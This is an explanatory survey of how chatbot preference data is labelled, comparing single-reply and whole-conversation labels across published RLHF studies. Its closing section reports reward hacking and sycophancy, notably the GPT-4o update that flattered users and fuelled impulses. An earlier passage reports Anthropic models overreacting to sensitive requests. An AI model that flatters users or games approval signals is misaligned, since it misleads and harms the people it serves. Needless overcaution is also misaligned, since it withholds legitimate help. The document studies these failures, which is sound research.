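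Actual reward models give similar scores to similar replies, so labels from one conversation can inform scores in another. The upper bound that Zhan and colleagues proved allows for this because it depends on how much the reward models that fit the past comparisons could still differ in how they score the new policy. If rewards depend on a modest number of features that many conversations share, this difference can be small even when the exact sequences never recur. How well dialogue labels can train a chatbot then depends largely on whether its reward model has learned the right features.

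## Choosing between replies in a fixed context: the usual way to collect training data

In most published preference data for training chatbots, annotators judge replies in a given context, usually by choosing between two or more candidates. Developers settled on this design in 2022 and 2023, and recent public datasets still use it.

### Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its comparisons. A crowdworker wrote a message asking for help with any task that could be done in text, and saw two replies, from the same model or from two different ones. The crowdworker marked which reply was more helpful and honest, and how strongly they preferred it. They then wrote a follow-up to that reply and got two more. A conversation typically produced about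 four comparisons, and Anthropic discarded those with the weakest preferences.

This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. In another 44,000, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and selected them for how well they wrote, not how accurately they labelled.

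*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. To compare replies, raters read an unfinished dialogue, picked the best of several continuations, and then did the same for the next message. A model also wrote the candidates for the user's messages, so raters chose what both sides said without writing any of it.

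Most of Sparrow's comparisons had four candidate replies, two of which quoted evidence from the web. The chosen reply counts as better than each of the others, so one choice among four gives three training pairs. The 49,861 choices gave about 121,000 pairs, though pairs from the same choice are not independent. DeepMind also reused 23,412 comparisons from an earlier question-answering system.

Sparrow's training data also included a dialogue-level label. In a separate task, participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and marked after the conversation whether it had. Labelling the whole dialogue suits rules, because one violation anywhere in the conversation is enough to break the rule. Glaese and colleagues collected 14,576 such dialogues and trained a second reward model on the labels.

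Meta used the pairwise method on a much larger scale for *Llama 2*. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and graded their preference on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure". Both replies followed the same earlier dialogue. The dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, counting a message and its reply as one turn. The first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356.

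### Practice since 2024

Meta kept the method for its next generation of models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators talk to the models and compare two replies at every turn. They can then edit the better reply, which ranks the edited version first, the chosen reply second and the rejected one third. Meta splits each dialogue into one example per turn and trains only on pairs with a clear preference.

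Annotators for Community Alignment, the dataset that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), chose among four replies at each of two to four turns and wrote every user message after the first themselves. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used histories from real users' chats and had annotators judge only the last reply. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), three annotators independently chose the best of several candidate replies at selected turns of recorded conversations about film recommendations, and the majority decided.

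Exceptions include *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images in which people give preferences for both single turns and whole conversations. The leading laboratories may also collect their private data differently. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, but this does not show which unit the specialists judged.

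| Source | Comparisons | Candidates | Length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 162,000 | 2 | About 4 comparisons per conversation | 63% |
| Glaese and colleagues | 49,861 | Mostly 4 | – | 67% (alpha 0.44) |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | 2 | 3.9 exchanges | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 233,319 | 4 | 2 to 4 exchanges | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | 2 | 3.5 turns of context | 0.89 |

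The agreement figures measure different things. Anthropic's 63% is how often its researchers and crowdworkers made the same choice on about 320 comparisons. Random choices would agree half the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.26. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was worse than the rest of their data. Sparrow's 67% comes from a test with three candidates, where chance agreement is lower. Meta's figures use a statistic called Gwet's AC2 and are for its final evaluation rather than its training labels.

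NVIDIA's researchers calculated their weighted kappa of 0.89 after filtering the labels. Three to five people labelled each pair of replies on a scale from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better". Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They also credit stricter recruitment and quality control for the apparently large improvement, but this kind of filtering would raise agreement even among careless annotators.

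### Why the design spread

When two candidates answer the same message after the same history, any difference between them belongs to the reply. Two finished conversations can differ because one user was friendlier or asked an easier question. The Bradley–Terry model shows the advantage exactly. Suppose the score of reply *y* after history *x* has a part *h* that depends only on the history and a part *g* that depends on the reply as well:

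$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \left[h(x) + g(x,A)\right] - \left[h(x) + g(x,B)\right] = g(x,A) - g(x,B)$$

The history's part cancels, so a difficult user or a poor earlier answer doesn't favour either candidate.

This method also produces more labels for the amount of reading. A crowdworker who compares two replies at each of four exchanges reads eight replies and gives four labels. Comparing two finished conversations of the same length also means reading eight replies, along with two sets of user messages, but gives only one label. That label may carry more information if the rater weighs the whole conversation precisely, but a developer can't count on this.

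Labels on single replies also fit standard RLHF, which trains on one reply at a time and needs no user to respond. Anthropic used the conversation histories from its comparisons as training prompts and could easily add more by having a language model write user messages. It got 369,000 of its 506,000 prompts this way.

For many conversations, the choice of unit makes no difference. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of a million real chats, have more than one turn. The other 59% end after a single reply, so judging the reply is the same as judging the conversation. But if the multi-turn conversations averaged four replies each, they would account for nearly three quarters of all replies.

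### Histories the model would not have produced

The reward model learns from the conversation histories that raters saw, which can differ from the ones a chatbot creates in use. NVIDIA's dataset, for instance, takes its user messages from real chats with ChatGPT, but Wang and colleagues did not want ChatGPT's replies in the data, even as context. They replaced the earlier replies with new ones from other models and left the user's messages unchanged. In the dinner example, the user could then complain about prawns in a menu that no longer contains any. Wang and colleagues checked about a hundred of these conversations and found that such problems were rare. They add that odd histories might make a model better at handling confused users.

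Meta faced the same difficulty when it compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT. A history written with one model might favour that model, so its annotators created histories in four ways: with ChatGPT, with Llama 2, with whichever gave the better reply at each turn, or with the two alternating. This is fairer than using one model throughout, but in the mixed histories each model must continue from replies it did not write.

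Choosing the better reply at every turn also produces histories with fewer assistant mistakes than conversations in real use. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, independently of the other, and the rater always notices. The conversation then continues from a mistaken reply only if both candidates are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. After four exchanges, about 4% of the collected histories contain a mistake by the assistant. A chatbot in use generates only one reply per turn, so about 34% of its conversations would contain a mistake by that point. Real raters miss some mistakes, and two candidates often make the same one, so the true gap is smaller, but the data still contain relatively few cases in which the assistant has to recover from its own error.

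Anthropic's red-teaming data had the opposite problem, because crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply each time and the conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that their models never learned how to give a sophisticated answer to a harmful request beyond the first turn. They had hoped for a model that would explain its objections and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, an approach they called "hostage negotiation". Early versions instead overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to continue conversations from the better reply.

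Sparrow's training reduced the mismatch in another way. After Sparrow wrote a reply, DeepMind could add it to the history and start a later training episode from there, up to a limit of 12 messages. Sparrow also wrote the user's messages, so it trained on conversations it had generated itself. But each episode still covered only one message, and the reward model had been trained on histories that raters had steered.

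### Faults that a choice between two replies cannot punish

The cancellation that makes these comparisons clean also removes information about whether one history leaves the conversation in a better position than another. The choices show only which reply is better after a given history. In the dinner example, comparisons made after the user has mentioned the coeliac child can teach the model to write a good menu, but not that finding out about the child was valuable.

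Anthropic's crowdworkers saw how the conversation continued after the chosen reply, but only once they had given the label. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in how they trained Sparrow to search. The preference model scored each search query "myopically", before Sparrow had written the answer it was searching for. Glaese and colleagues suggest that the query's reward could also include the reward for the answer.

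A fault that both candidates share also goes unpunished. If an assistant ends every reply with an offer of further help, both candidates will probably contain one, and the rater's choice can't count against it. If only one of them does, the rater may find the offer friendly. It becomes tiresome around the tenth time, but collected conversations that average three or four exchanges seldom get that far. (Flattery, which can win approval on the spot, may spread in the same way.)

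In early rounds of work on Llama 3, Meta's researchers noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in their mostly model-written training data. They had to deal with these habits separately, using rules to find overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and limiting how many examples contained them. Each apology may have been reasonable where it appeared, and the same can be true of a habit repeated within one conversation.

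Llama 2 had a more serious fault that spanned several turns. When a user began by telling an early version to act as a certain public figure, it soon stopped following the instruction. In Meta's tests it could still recall such details at turn 2, but only 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. Researchers fixed this without preference labels. They repeated the instruction in every user message while the model generated replies, then deleted it from all but the first message and trained on the result. The new version recalled the details every time, even at turn 20. Choosing between two replies can't correct the fault if both ignore the instruction, but this doesn't prove that reply-in-context labels caused it, since the training data may simply have had few such instructions.

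Comparisons also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's reward model predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between replies from its initial model, but only 67% for replies from its most recently trained models. Meta's annotators marked more and more pairs as "negligibly better/ unsure" with each batch. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched their choices on only 55% of such pairs, compared with 81% of pairs where they rated one reply significantly better. Two models whose single replies are nearly equal may still differ in how they handle a longer conversation, which these pairs don't show.

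### MUSIC: pairs that differ over several turns

*MUSIC*, a paper from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, argues that this gap in the data weakens reward models. It notes that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges or of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. These datasets contain few examples that could train a reward model to judge qualities such as consistency, which depend on several replies together.

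The researchers generated their pairs in five steps:

1. They take a conversation from an existing dataset and cut it off after a randomly chosen turn.
2. They make two copies, and a language model continues both, playing the user and the assistant.
3. In one copy, the assistant answers each message normally.
4. In the other, a hidden instruction tells the assistant to invent a related but different request and answer that well. The transcript keeps the user's original message, so the reply looks competent but misses the point.
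5. After up to five such turns, the normal copy becomes the preferred conversation and the other the rejected one.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both parts. The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from Skywork, a standard preference dataset, and trained a reward model on the combined set using the Bradley–Terry loss. The baseline was a reward model trained on the Skywork pairs alone.

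To test the reward models, the researchers had a small chatbot write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, while Gemini played the user. The reward model picked one candidate at each turn, and the conversation continued from there. Gemini then compared the finished conversations in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. It consistently preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained reward model, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates.

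With the new pairs, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2% on RewardBench, a test consisting mostly of single exchanges. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Wang and colleagues consider RewardBench outdated, because the best reward models exceed 95% and some of its questions contain accidental clues to the right answer.

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that contrasts over several turns caused the improvement. The MUSIC-trained model had 42% more training pairs, and the experiment didn't include a model trained with 31,000 extra pairs that differed only in the last reply. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the baseline went through its data about 2.2 times and the MUSIC-trained model about 1.5 times. The researchers recommend fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting, which means learning the examples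 too closely to do well on new ones. Gemini also wrote the training pairs and judged the outcome, with no human raters involved, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences.

Every altered reply in the rejected conversations answers the wrong request, which a rater could usually see from that exchange alone. A reward model could therefore learn to reject these conversations by spotting any one bad reply, without comparing turns. A harder test of whether it can judge a conversation as a whole would use pairs in which each reply is acceptable but the fourth contradicts the second, or in which an early question proves useful later.

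### Asking raters to think ahead

A simpler remedy would be to keep the comparisons but ask raters to choose the reply they expect to lead to the better conversation, not the one that looks best now. In the dinner example, a thoughtful rater can guess that a family may have dietary needs that nobody has mentioned. If raters correctly predicted how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation, their labels would reflect its long-run value, and a developer could keep training one reply at a time.

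The prediction is difficult, though, because it depends on what this particular assistant will do with the user's answer. A question about diets is worth asking only if the assistant then uses the answer. The same question may deserve a lower rating when a weak model asks it than when a strong one does, and the right label can change as training improves the model.

Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to anticipate how a reply will affect the rest of a conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) used an automated search to rank pairs of replies by how the conversation might develop afterwards. The conversations were about emotional support or persuading someone to donate to charity. Two annotators then judged 160 pairs of each kind. When they disagreed with the automated ranking, they had often called the pair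 a tie, and the researchers suggest that they couldn't anticipate how the conversation would develop. The ties might also be correct, if the search had exaggerated small differences. And the annotators were told to favour replies that encouraged users to open up or made them more willing to donate, which is not quite the same as being told to predict the rest of the conversation.

*When and How to Ask* splits the decision into steps. Before comparing candidates, annotators decide whether the assistant needs to ask about the user's preferences. If it does, they choose a way of asking, then the best wording, and then check whether the result improves on the original reply. A rater who has just decided that a question is necessary is less likely to mark it down for delaying the answer. The method still depends on the rater's guess about what the question will achieve, and it covers only questions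 about preferences, not other replies whose benefits come later. A Google experiment with teaching dialogues tested the general instruction to look ahead. It compared training on labels from raters given that instruction with training on judgments of whole conversations.

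## Google's teaching-dialogue experiment: training on turn or conversation preferences

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of small language model on preferences between single replies and on preferences between whole conversations. Although the title refers to human feedback, a language model provided all the preference labels in the experiment.

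Shani and colleagues argue that a reply's worth can depend on what happens later in the conversation. A seller's very high opening price may look like a mistake but be part of a plan that ends in a better sale. The same goes for a clarifying question. They warn that labelling single replies before their effects are known could lead to "destructive biases". Collecting more labels can average out raters' random errors, but if raters tend to undervalue questions, more labels will only reinforce that bias in the reward model.

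### A simulated teacher and student

The researchers ran their test in a simulated classroom called Education Dialogue. They had Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, write conversations in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis, the Cold War or Medusa. Each student prefers one of four ways of learning: discussion, lectures, hands-on activities, or creative work such as stories and games. Some students become rude, anxious or frustrated when taught another way. The teacher also has a favourite method and does not know the student's beforehand.

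In one sample conversation about the periodic table, the student asks for a discussion. The teacher refuses, calls class discussions a waste of time and blames the student for not understanding. In another, the teacher, who usually lectures, agrees to try a discussion, and the student ends by thanking the teacher for a clear explanation.

The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models on these conversations, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. Both came from Google's T5 family, in sizes of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers applied preference training only to the teacher.

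The researchers created conversation-level labels by showing Gemini two finished conversations and asking which was better. Their prompt described a good teacher as clear, enthusiastic and open to questions, and a good interaction as one where the student feels comfortable asking for clarification and challenging ideas. It did not instruct Gemini to consider accuracy, although the teacher in one sample conversation lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War. The prompt also stressed elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", so the preferred teacher may be more pleasant to learn from without teaching the student more.

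### Two ways to label single replies

For the turn-level labels, the teacher model wrote two replies at the same point in a conversation. The researchers labelled these pairs in two ways, which gave them two baselines.

In the simpler one, Gemini read the conversation so far, both replies and a prompt listing the same qualities as before. It had to assume that the conversation would continue from one of the replies and choose which would lead to a better interaction. This applies the instruction to think ahead to a language model instead of a person.

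In the other baseline, the simulated teacher and student continued the conversation from each reply to the end. Gemini compared the two finished conversations using the original prompt, and the reply that had led to the better one became the preferred reply. Gemini no longer had to guess what would follow, but the label still went to a single reply. (The training method that Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, propose also relies on pairs of continuations from a shared history.)

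### Working back from the end of the conversation

Conversation-level training used Gemini's choices between complete conversations, which shared a topic but could differ from the first reply onward. Shani and colleagues tried two methods. One fits a Bradley–Terry reward model that scores a finished conversation. The other trains a preference model that takes two finished conversations and predicts which one wins, without scoring either. The second method can handle circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can represent.

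Both kinds tackle the credit assignment problem with a value function, which estimates how well the conversation will turn out from a given point. For the preference-based kind, the value of giving reply *y* after history *x* is

$$Q(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,P(\text{finished conversation beats } \pi') \;-\; \beta \sum_{\text{turns from } x \text{ on}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) \;\middle|\; x, y\right]$$

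Here π is the teacher in training and π′ is a rival teacher. The first term is the probability that the finished conversation is preferred to the rival's on the same topic. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, summed over the remaining turns.

Suppose, leaving the penalty aside, that the teacher's conversations beat the rival's 60% of the time when the teacher first asks how the student likes to learn, and 45% of the time when it starts lecturing. If it currently asks in a third of cases, it wins 50% of the time overall. Compared with that average, asking has an advantage of 0.10 and lecturing has a disadvantage of 0.05. Training makes replies with an advantage more likely, even if nobody labelled the question itself.

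The rival's conversation starts from the beginning, not from history *x*. If the teacher has already annoyed the student, even the best available reply will have a low value, because the rival may never have done so. The low value counts against the earlier reply that annoyed the student.

In the preference-based algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the teacher's rival is its own current version. Shani and colleagues proved that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the penalty is included. The proof covers an idealised version that stores a separate set of probabilities for every situation. For the experiment, the researchers used neural networks for the policy and value function, and simplified the update. They also tried a variant, MTPO-τ, that partly mixes the current teacher with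 the starting model. This makes its conversations more varied, which may give it more informative comparisons to learn from.

### The margins

The researchers first compared all the methods using a smaller judge, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XL. They then compared the main candidates using Gemini Ultra, with 1,000 conversations per comparison. The table shows the Gemini results. "Turn-level" is the simpler baseline, and like "conversation-level", it uses a Bradley–Terry reward model. The starting model was trained to play the teacher but had no preference training.

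| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level beats the starting model | 79% | 71% |
| Conversation-level beats the starting model | 84% | 90% |
| Conversation-level beats turn-level | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ beats turn-level | 72% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO-τ beats conversation-level | 71% | 86% |

One cell has two figures because the paper's two win rates for that pairing don't add up to 100%, as they should. The paper reports 95.1% for MTPO-τ against the turn-level model and 6.9% for the turn-level model against MTPO-τ.

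The comparison between the two reward-trained models is the best guide to the effect of the annotation unit, because MTPO-τ differs from the turn-level model in its algorithm as well as its labels. The algorithm clearly matters, since MTPO-τ also easily beat the other conversation-level model.

The 55% win rate at the smaller size is a weak result. With a thousand conversations, such a lead is unlikely to come from the choice of conversations alone, but retraining the same method can also change the result. Shani and colleagues trained each method three times and compared every run with every other using the smaller judge. Conversation-level training beat the turn-level baseline 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between pairings. If Gemini's verdicts varied as much, a 5-point lead could come from chance differences between training runs.

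The larger model's 82% is much harder to dismiss, but part of the wider margin comes from the baseline doing worse. The baseline's win rate against its own starting model fell from 79% to 71%, while the win rate for conversation-level training rose from 84% to 90%.

The smaller judge preferred the turn-level model to the starting model 84% of the time, and the conversation-level model to the starting model 79% of the time. But when it compared the two trained models directly, it preferred the conversation-level one 60% of the time. If each model had a single Bradley–Terry score, the first two figures would imply a rate of about 42%. One possible reason for the difference is that the two methods improve different lessons. A developer who had compared each model only with the starting model would have chosen turn-level preferences.

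### Selling cars

Shani and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the simulated agent was a car dealer and the reward was the sale price. This let them test whether comparisons of whole conversations lose much information compared with knowing the price. They produced the preferences by putting the prices of two sales into the Bradley–Terry formula.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 from preferences alone. When the methods learned from a fixed set of preference data, MTPO reached 58.6 and the reward-model version reached 53.2. Each average covers five training runs and has a margin of error of 0.3 or less. So choices between finished conversations can be nearly as useful as exact scores, at least when the choices depend on a single number.

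Unfortunately, the car-dealer test did not include turn-level labels, even though the researchers themselves gave the high opening price as an example of a move that a turn-level rater might misjudge.

### Does the unit explain the result?

Shani and colleagues present the teaching experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the models were small and the environments artificial. They also say that their aim was to match Gemini's preferences, so human judges would only have stood in for Gemini. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it doesn't show how people would compare with Gemini at either task. People may get tired of reading long lessons or give too much weight to the ending, and they may be better or worse than Gemini at guessing how a 3-billion-parameter student will react to a question.

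The classroom is also an unusually favourable setting for conversation-level labels. Every student has a preference that the teacher doesn't know, and many react badly if the teacher ignores it, so the setup deliberately makes it valuable to find out early. The margins would probably be smaller for requests that a chatbot can answer well at once.

The numbers of turn-level and conversation-level labels may not have matched either, and each conversation-level label takes more reading. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know which unit gives the better model for the same labelling time, and comparing finished models can show this only if the labelling budgets were equal.

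The training method also changed with the unit of annotation. The turn-level baselines treated each reply as a separate problem, as standard RLHF does. Conversation-level training had the teacher hold complete conversations and used a value function to assign credit to earlier replies. Some of the improvement could come from this training method rather than from the conversation-level labels. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have trained the teacher on the sum of turn-level rewards over a conversation.

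The played-out baseline provides a little evidence here, because its labels came from finished conversations. It did no better than the simpler baseline, winning 48.5% of their comparisons. Conversation-level training beat it 59% of the time, so judging the endings was not enough to close the gap.

### Three explanations from the researchers

Shani and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. One is that turn-level reward models are inaccurate because it is hard to judge how a single reply affects a whole conversation. As evidence, they point to a turn-level version of the preference-based algorithm, which won only 37% of comparisons with the reward-based version. They think the preference-based version did worse because it follows the faulty preference model more closely, while the reward-based version stays nearer to the starting model and so does less damage.

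Playing the conversations out should have helped if poor guesses were the only problem, but it may have replaced the errors from guessing with random variation in how each conversation went. Suppose one reply is better by 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but chance events in the rest of each conversation typically move its final score up or down by 3 points. The judge would then favour the better reply about 53% of the time, compared with 57% if nothing else differed. A developer would need roughly eight times as many labels to detect the same difference.

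The second explanation is that labels go out of date. A played-out label measures how well a reply works when the original teacher continues the conversation. If the teacher later learns to adapt its lesson to the student's answer, asking a question becomes more valuable, but the old label doesn't change. The conversation-level reward model was also trained on the original teacher's conversations, so its scores can become outdated too, but its value function keeps learning from the current teacher's conversations.

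Some methods update the values while still training one reply at a time. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* presents Iterative GRPO, which repeatedly collects conversations, estimates each reply's long-run value from the outcomes, and uses that estimate as the reward in ordinary single-reply training. The paper proves that each round approximates a step of improvement on the whole conversation, and tests the method on simulated sales conversations.

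Finally, Shani and colleagues argue that turn-level preferences compare only replies that share a history, never conversations that took completely different courses. This explanation is less convincing, because an accurate comparison at an earlier turn would already favour the reply that avoids later problems. Their own theory shows that a teacher can improve the whole conversation by improving each reply according to its long-run value. Comparing different conversations may still matter if preferences are circular, because a continuation that is preferred to another from the same point may not be preferred to conversations that took a different path.

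### Emotional support: scoring replies by their effects

Two studies from 2026 found an advantage in scoring individual replies. Both trained chatbots to support distressed users simulated by language models, and scored each reply by how the simulated user changed afterwards.

Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, built a simulator that tracks the user's mood and understanding of the problem, and estimates whether the user currently needs comfort or practical guidance. Their training method, NeMo, samples four candidate replies at the same point in a conversation. For each, it resets the simulator to the user's mental state at that point, continues the conversation for a fixed number of turns, and measures how much the user has improved. Training then makes candidates that do better than the group's average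 more likely.

Looking two turns ahead worked best. The average of the final mood and understanding scores was 79.1 with a two-turn look-ahead, compared with 75.4 with one turn. That difference is well beyond the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.8. A three-turn look-ahead did worse than two, and Bo and colleagues suggest that later replies added noise. Such noise could also explain why the played-out labels in Google's experiment were disappointing, since those conversations ran to the end.

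Bo and colleagues also compared the two-turn method with scoring complete dialogues, giving both the same total number of simulated turns, and the two-turn method did better. This is a fairer test of the unit than their headline comparison with RLVER, an earlier system trained on whole dialogues, because NeMo and RLVER differ in more than the unit. RLVER scored 66.9, but supervised training alone brought NeMo to 73.5 before reinforcement learning began. The rewards also differ, since RLVER rewards only improvements in mood. Four people who compared complete conversations from the two systems preferred NeMo's on most criteria, but their judgments can't show how much of that came from the look-ahead.

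In the other study, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, represent what a user still needs as a point in three dimensions, one for each of three kinds of empathy. The origin means that the chatbot has met every need. An AI judge scores each reply, the point moves, and the reward is the reduction in its distance from the origin:

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. The whole-conversation reward is therefore the sum of the same judgments used for the turn-level rewards, and both methods use the same simulator and number of conversations. They differ in whether training uses the separate amounts or only their total, which makes this a cleaner test of credit assignment than Google's.

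The table shows scores on EMPA, a test of empathy over long conversations. The researchers tried two methods that use only the total. Their own method, MICA, gives half the weight to a reply's immediate reward and half to the rewards from that reply onwards, with later ones counting slightly less.

| Model | Before training | Total only (two methods) | Immediate reward | Immediate and later rewards |
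|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 and 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 and 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 and 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 and 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Immediate rewards beat the total for every model, by nearly 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 3 to 6 points for the others. Adding later rewards to the immediate ones improved all four models further. In separate tests on the two smallest models, combining the two generally worked better than using either alone.

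Zhang and colleagues also tried using the remaining distance as the reward instead of the change in distance. This worked less well because the distance depends mostly on earlier turns, so a poor reply in a conversation that was going well could get too much credit.

These results do not directly contradict Google's. In both emotional-support studies, the whole-dialogue methods gave every reply in a conversation the same credit, so a thoughtless remark in a successful conversation became more likely. Shani and colleagues used a value function to avoid this. The 2026 results are good evidence against spreading a final score evenly over ten to thirty replies, but they don't rule out that a good value function could learn from the same score.

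The turn-level signals also used much more information than a rater has when choosing between two unsent replies. Bo and colleagues observed how each reply affected the simulated user over the next two turns, and Zhang and colleagues had an estimate of the user's needs after every message. Raters in Google's simpler baseline had to predict such effects. Across the studies, the consequences of a reply contain useful information. The methods differ mainly in how much of the later conversation they use and how they divide credit among replies.

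*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar compromise, assigning values to support strategies by simulating at most three further turns. Its main automatic tests measure wording and the choice of strategy on existing datasets, so they provide little evidence about which unit produces better conversations.

### The missing test with human labels

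No published study appears to have repeated Google's comparison using human labels. *MUSIC* supports training on contrasts that span several turns, but its evidence also comes from a Gemini model. Human labels would be harder to collect for the methods that did best in emotional support. Once a person has read one reply, researchers can't return them to their earlier mental state to try another, as they can with a simulator. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that feedback after every turn is hard to obtain in many real settings.

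*InterMT* would be a natural starting point for a replication, since people labelled both single turns and whole conversations for it. A fair replication would give both groups of raters the same amount of time, tell the turn-level raters to think ahead, and train a chatbot on each set of labels with a method that can pass credit between turns. Other people would then talk to the chatbots and judge them without knowing which labels each was trained on.

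## What training can exploit: flattery, steering and the length of the rated unit

Training makes a chatbot better at earning good labels, but not necessarily more useful. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way its developers would not want. The form this takes depends partly on the unit of annotation. Labels on single replies can reward a message that pleases the user now but does harm later, while labels on whole conversations can reward an early message that serves only to raise the final score.

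### Thumbs-up feedback and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI revised the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

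ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is an optional turn-level rating by a participant. The update added a reward based on these ratings to OpenAI's other training signals. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful extra signal can do this. Suppose a candid reply scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 8. If approval makes up 10% of the reward, the candid reply wins by 6.8 to 6.2. At 30%, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4 and training starts to favour it.

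OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't blame the thumbs signal alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's accounts don't describe a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed is unknown. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

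The checks before release relied on similar feedback. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and got good results on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and product use. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A developer that trains and tests a model on the same kind of approval can't tell from the test whether users are approving of worse replies.

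OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch. It also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details of either.

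Rating whole conversations might not have prevented the problem. In the experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had interacted with a sycophantic model rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to want to return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed. A score at the end of the chat would probably have had the same bias. Flattery could also increase return visits, which OpenAI treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

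### The case against next-reply approval

In *Position*, a paper calling for chatbots that serve users' long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy is a predictable result of asking raters which reply is better. Raters judge how supportive a reply seems at that moment, so they favor agreement and reassurance. The model then learns to endorse the user's view when it only needed to be kind about it. A less welcome answer may take weeks to benefit the user, and the labels don't record that benefit.

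Their example is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the comforting reply is that the other person is probably just busy. That may be a good answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation, yet raters could prefer it to a blunter reply in every comparison.

The argument is plausible, but Anderson and colleagues didn't test it experimentally. Their evidence comes from other studies and press reports. Models endorse questionable views more often than people do, users follow personal advice from AI without their well-being improving, and some users have developed delusions during long exchanges in which a chatbot kept affirming them. This evidence gives good reason to think that chatbots validate users too much, but it doesn't show that next-reply labels are the cause, because none of it compares models trained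 on labels for different units.

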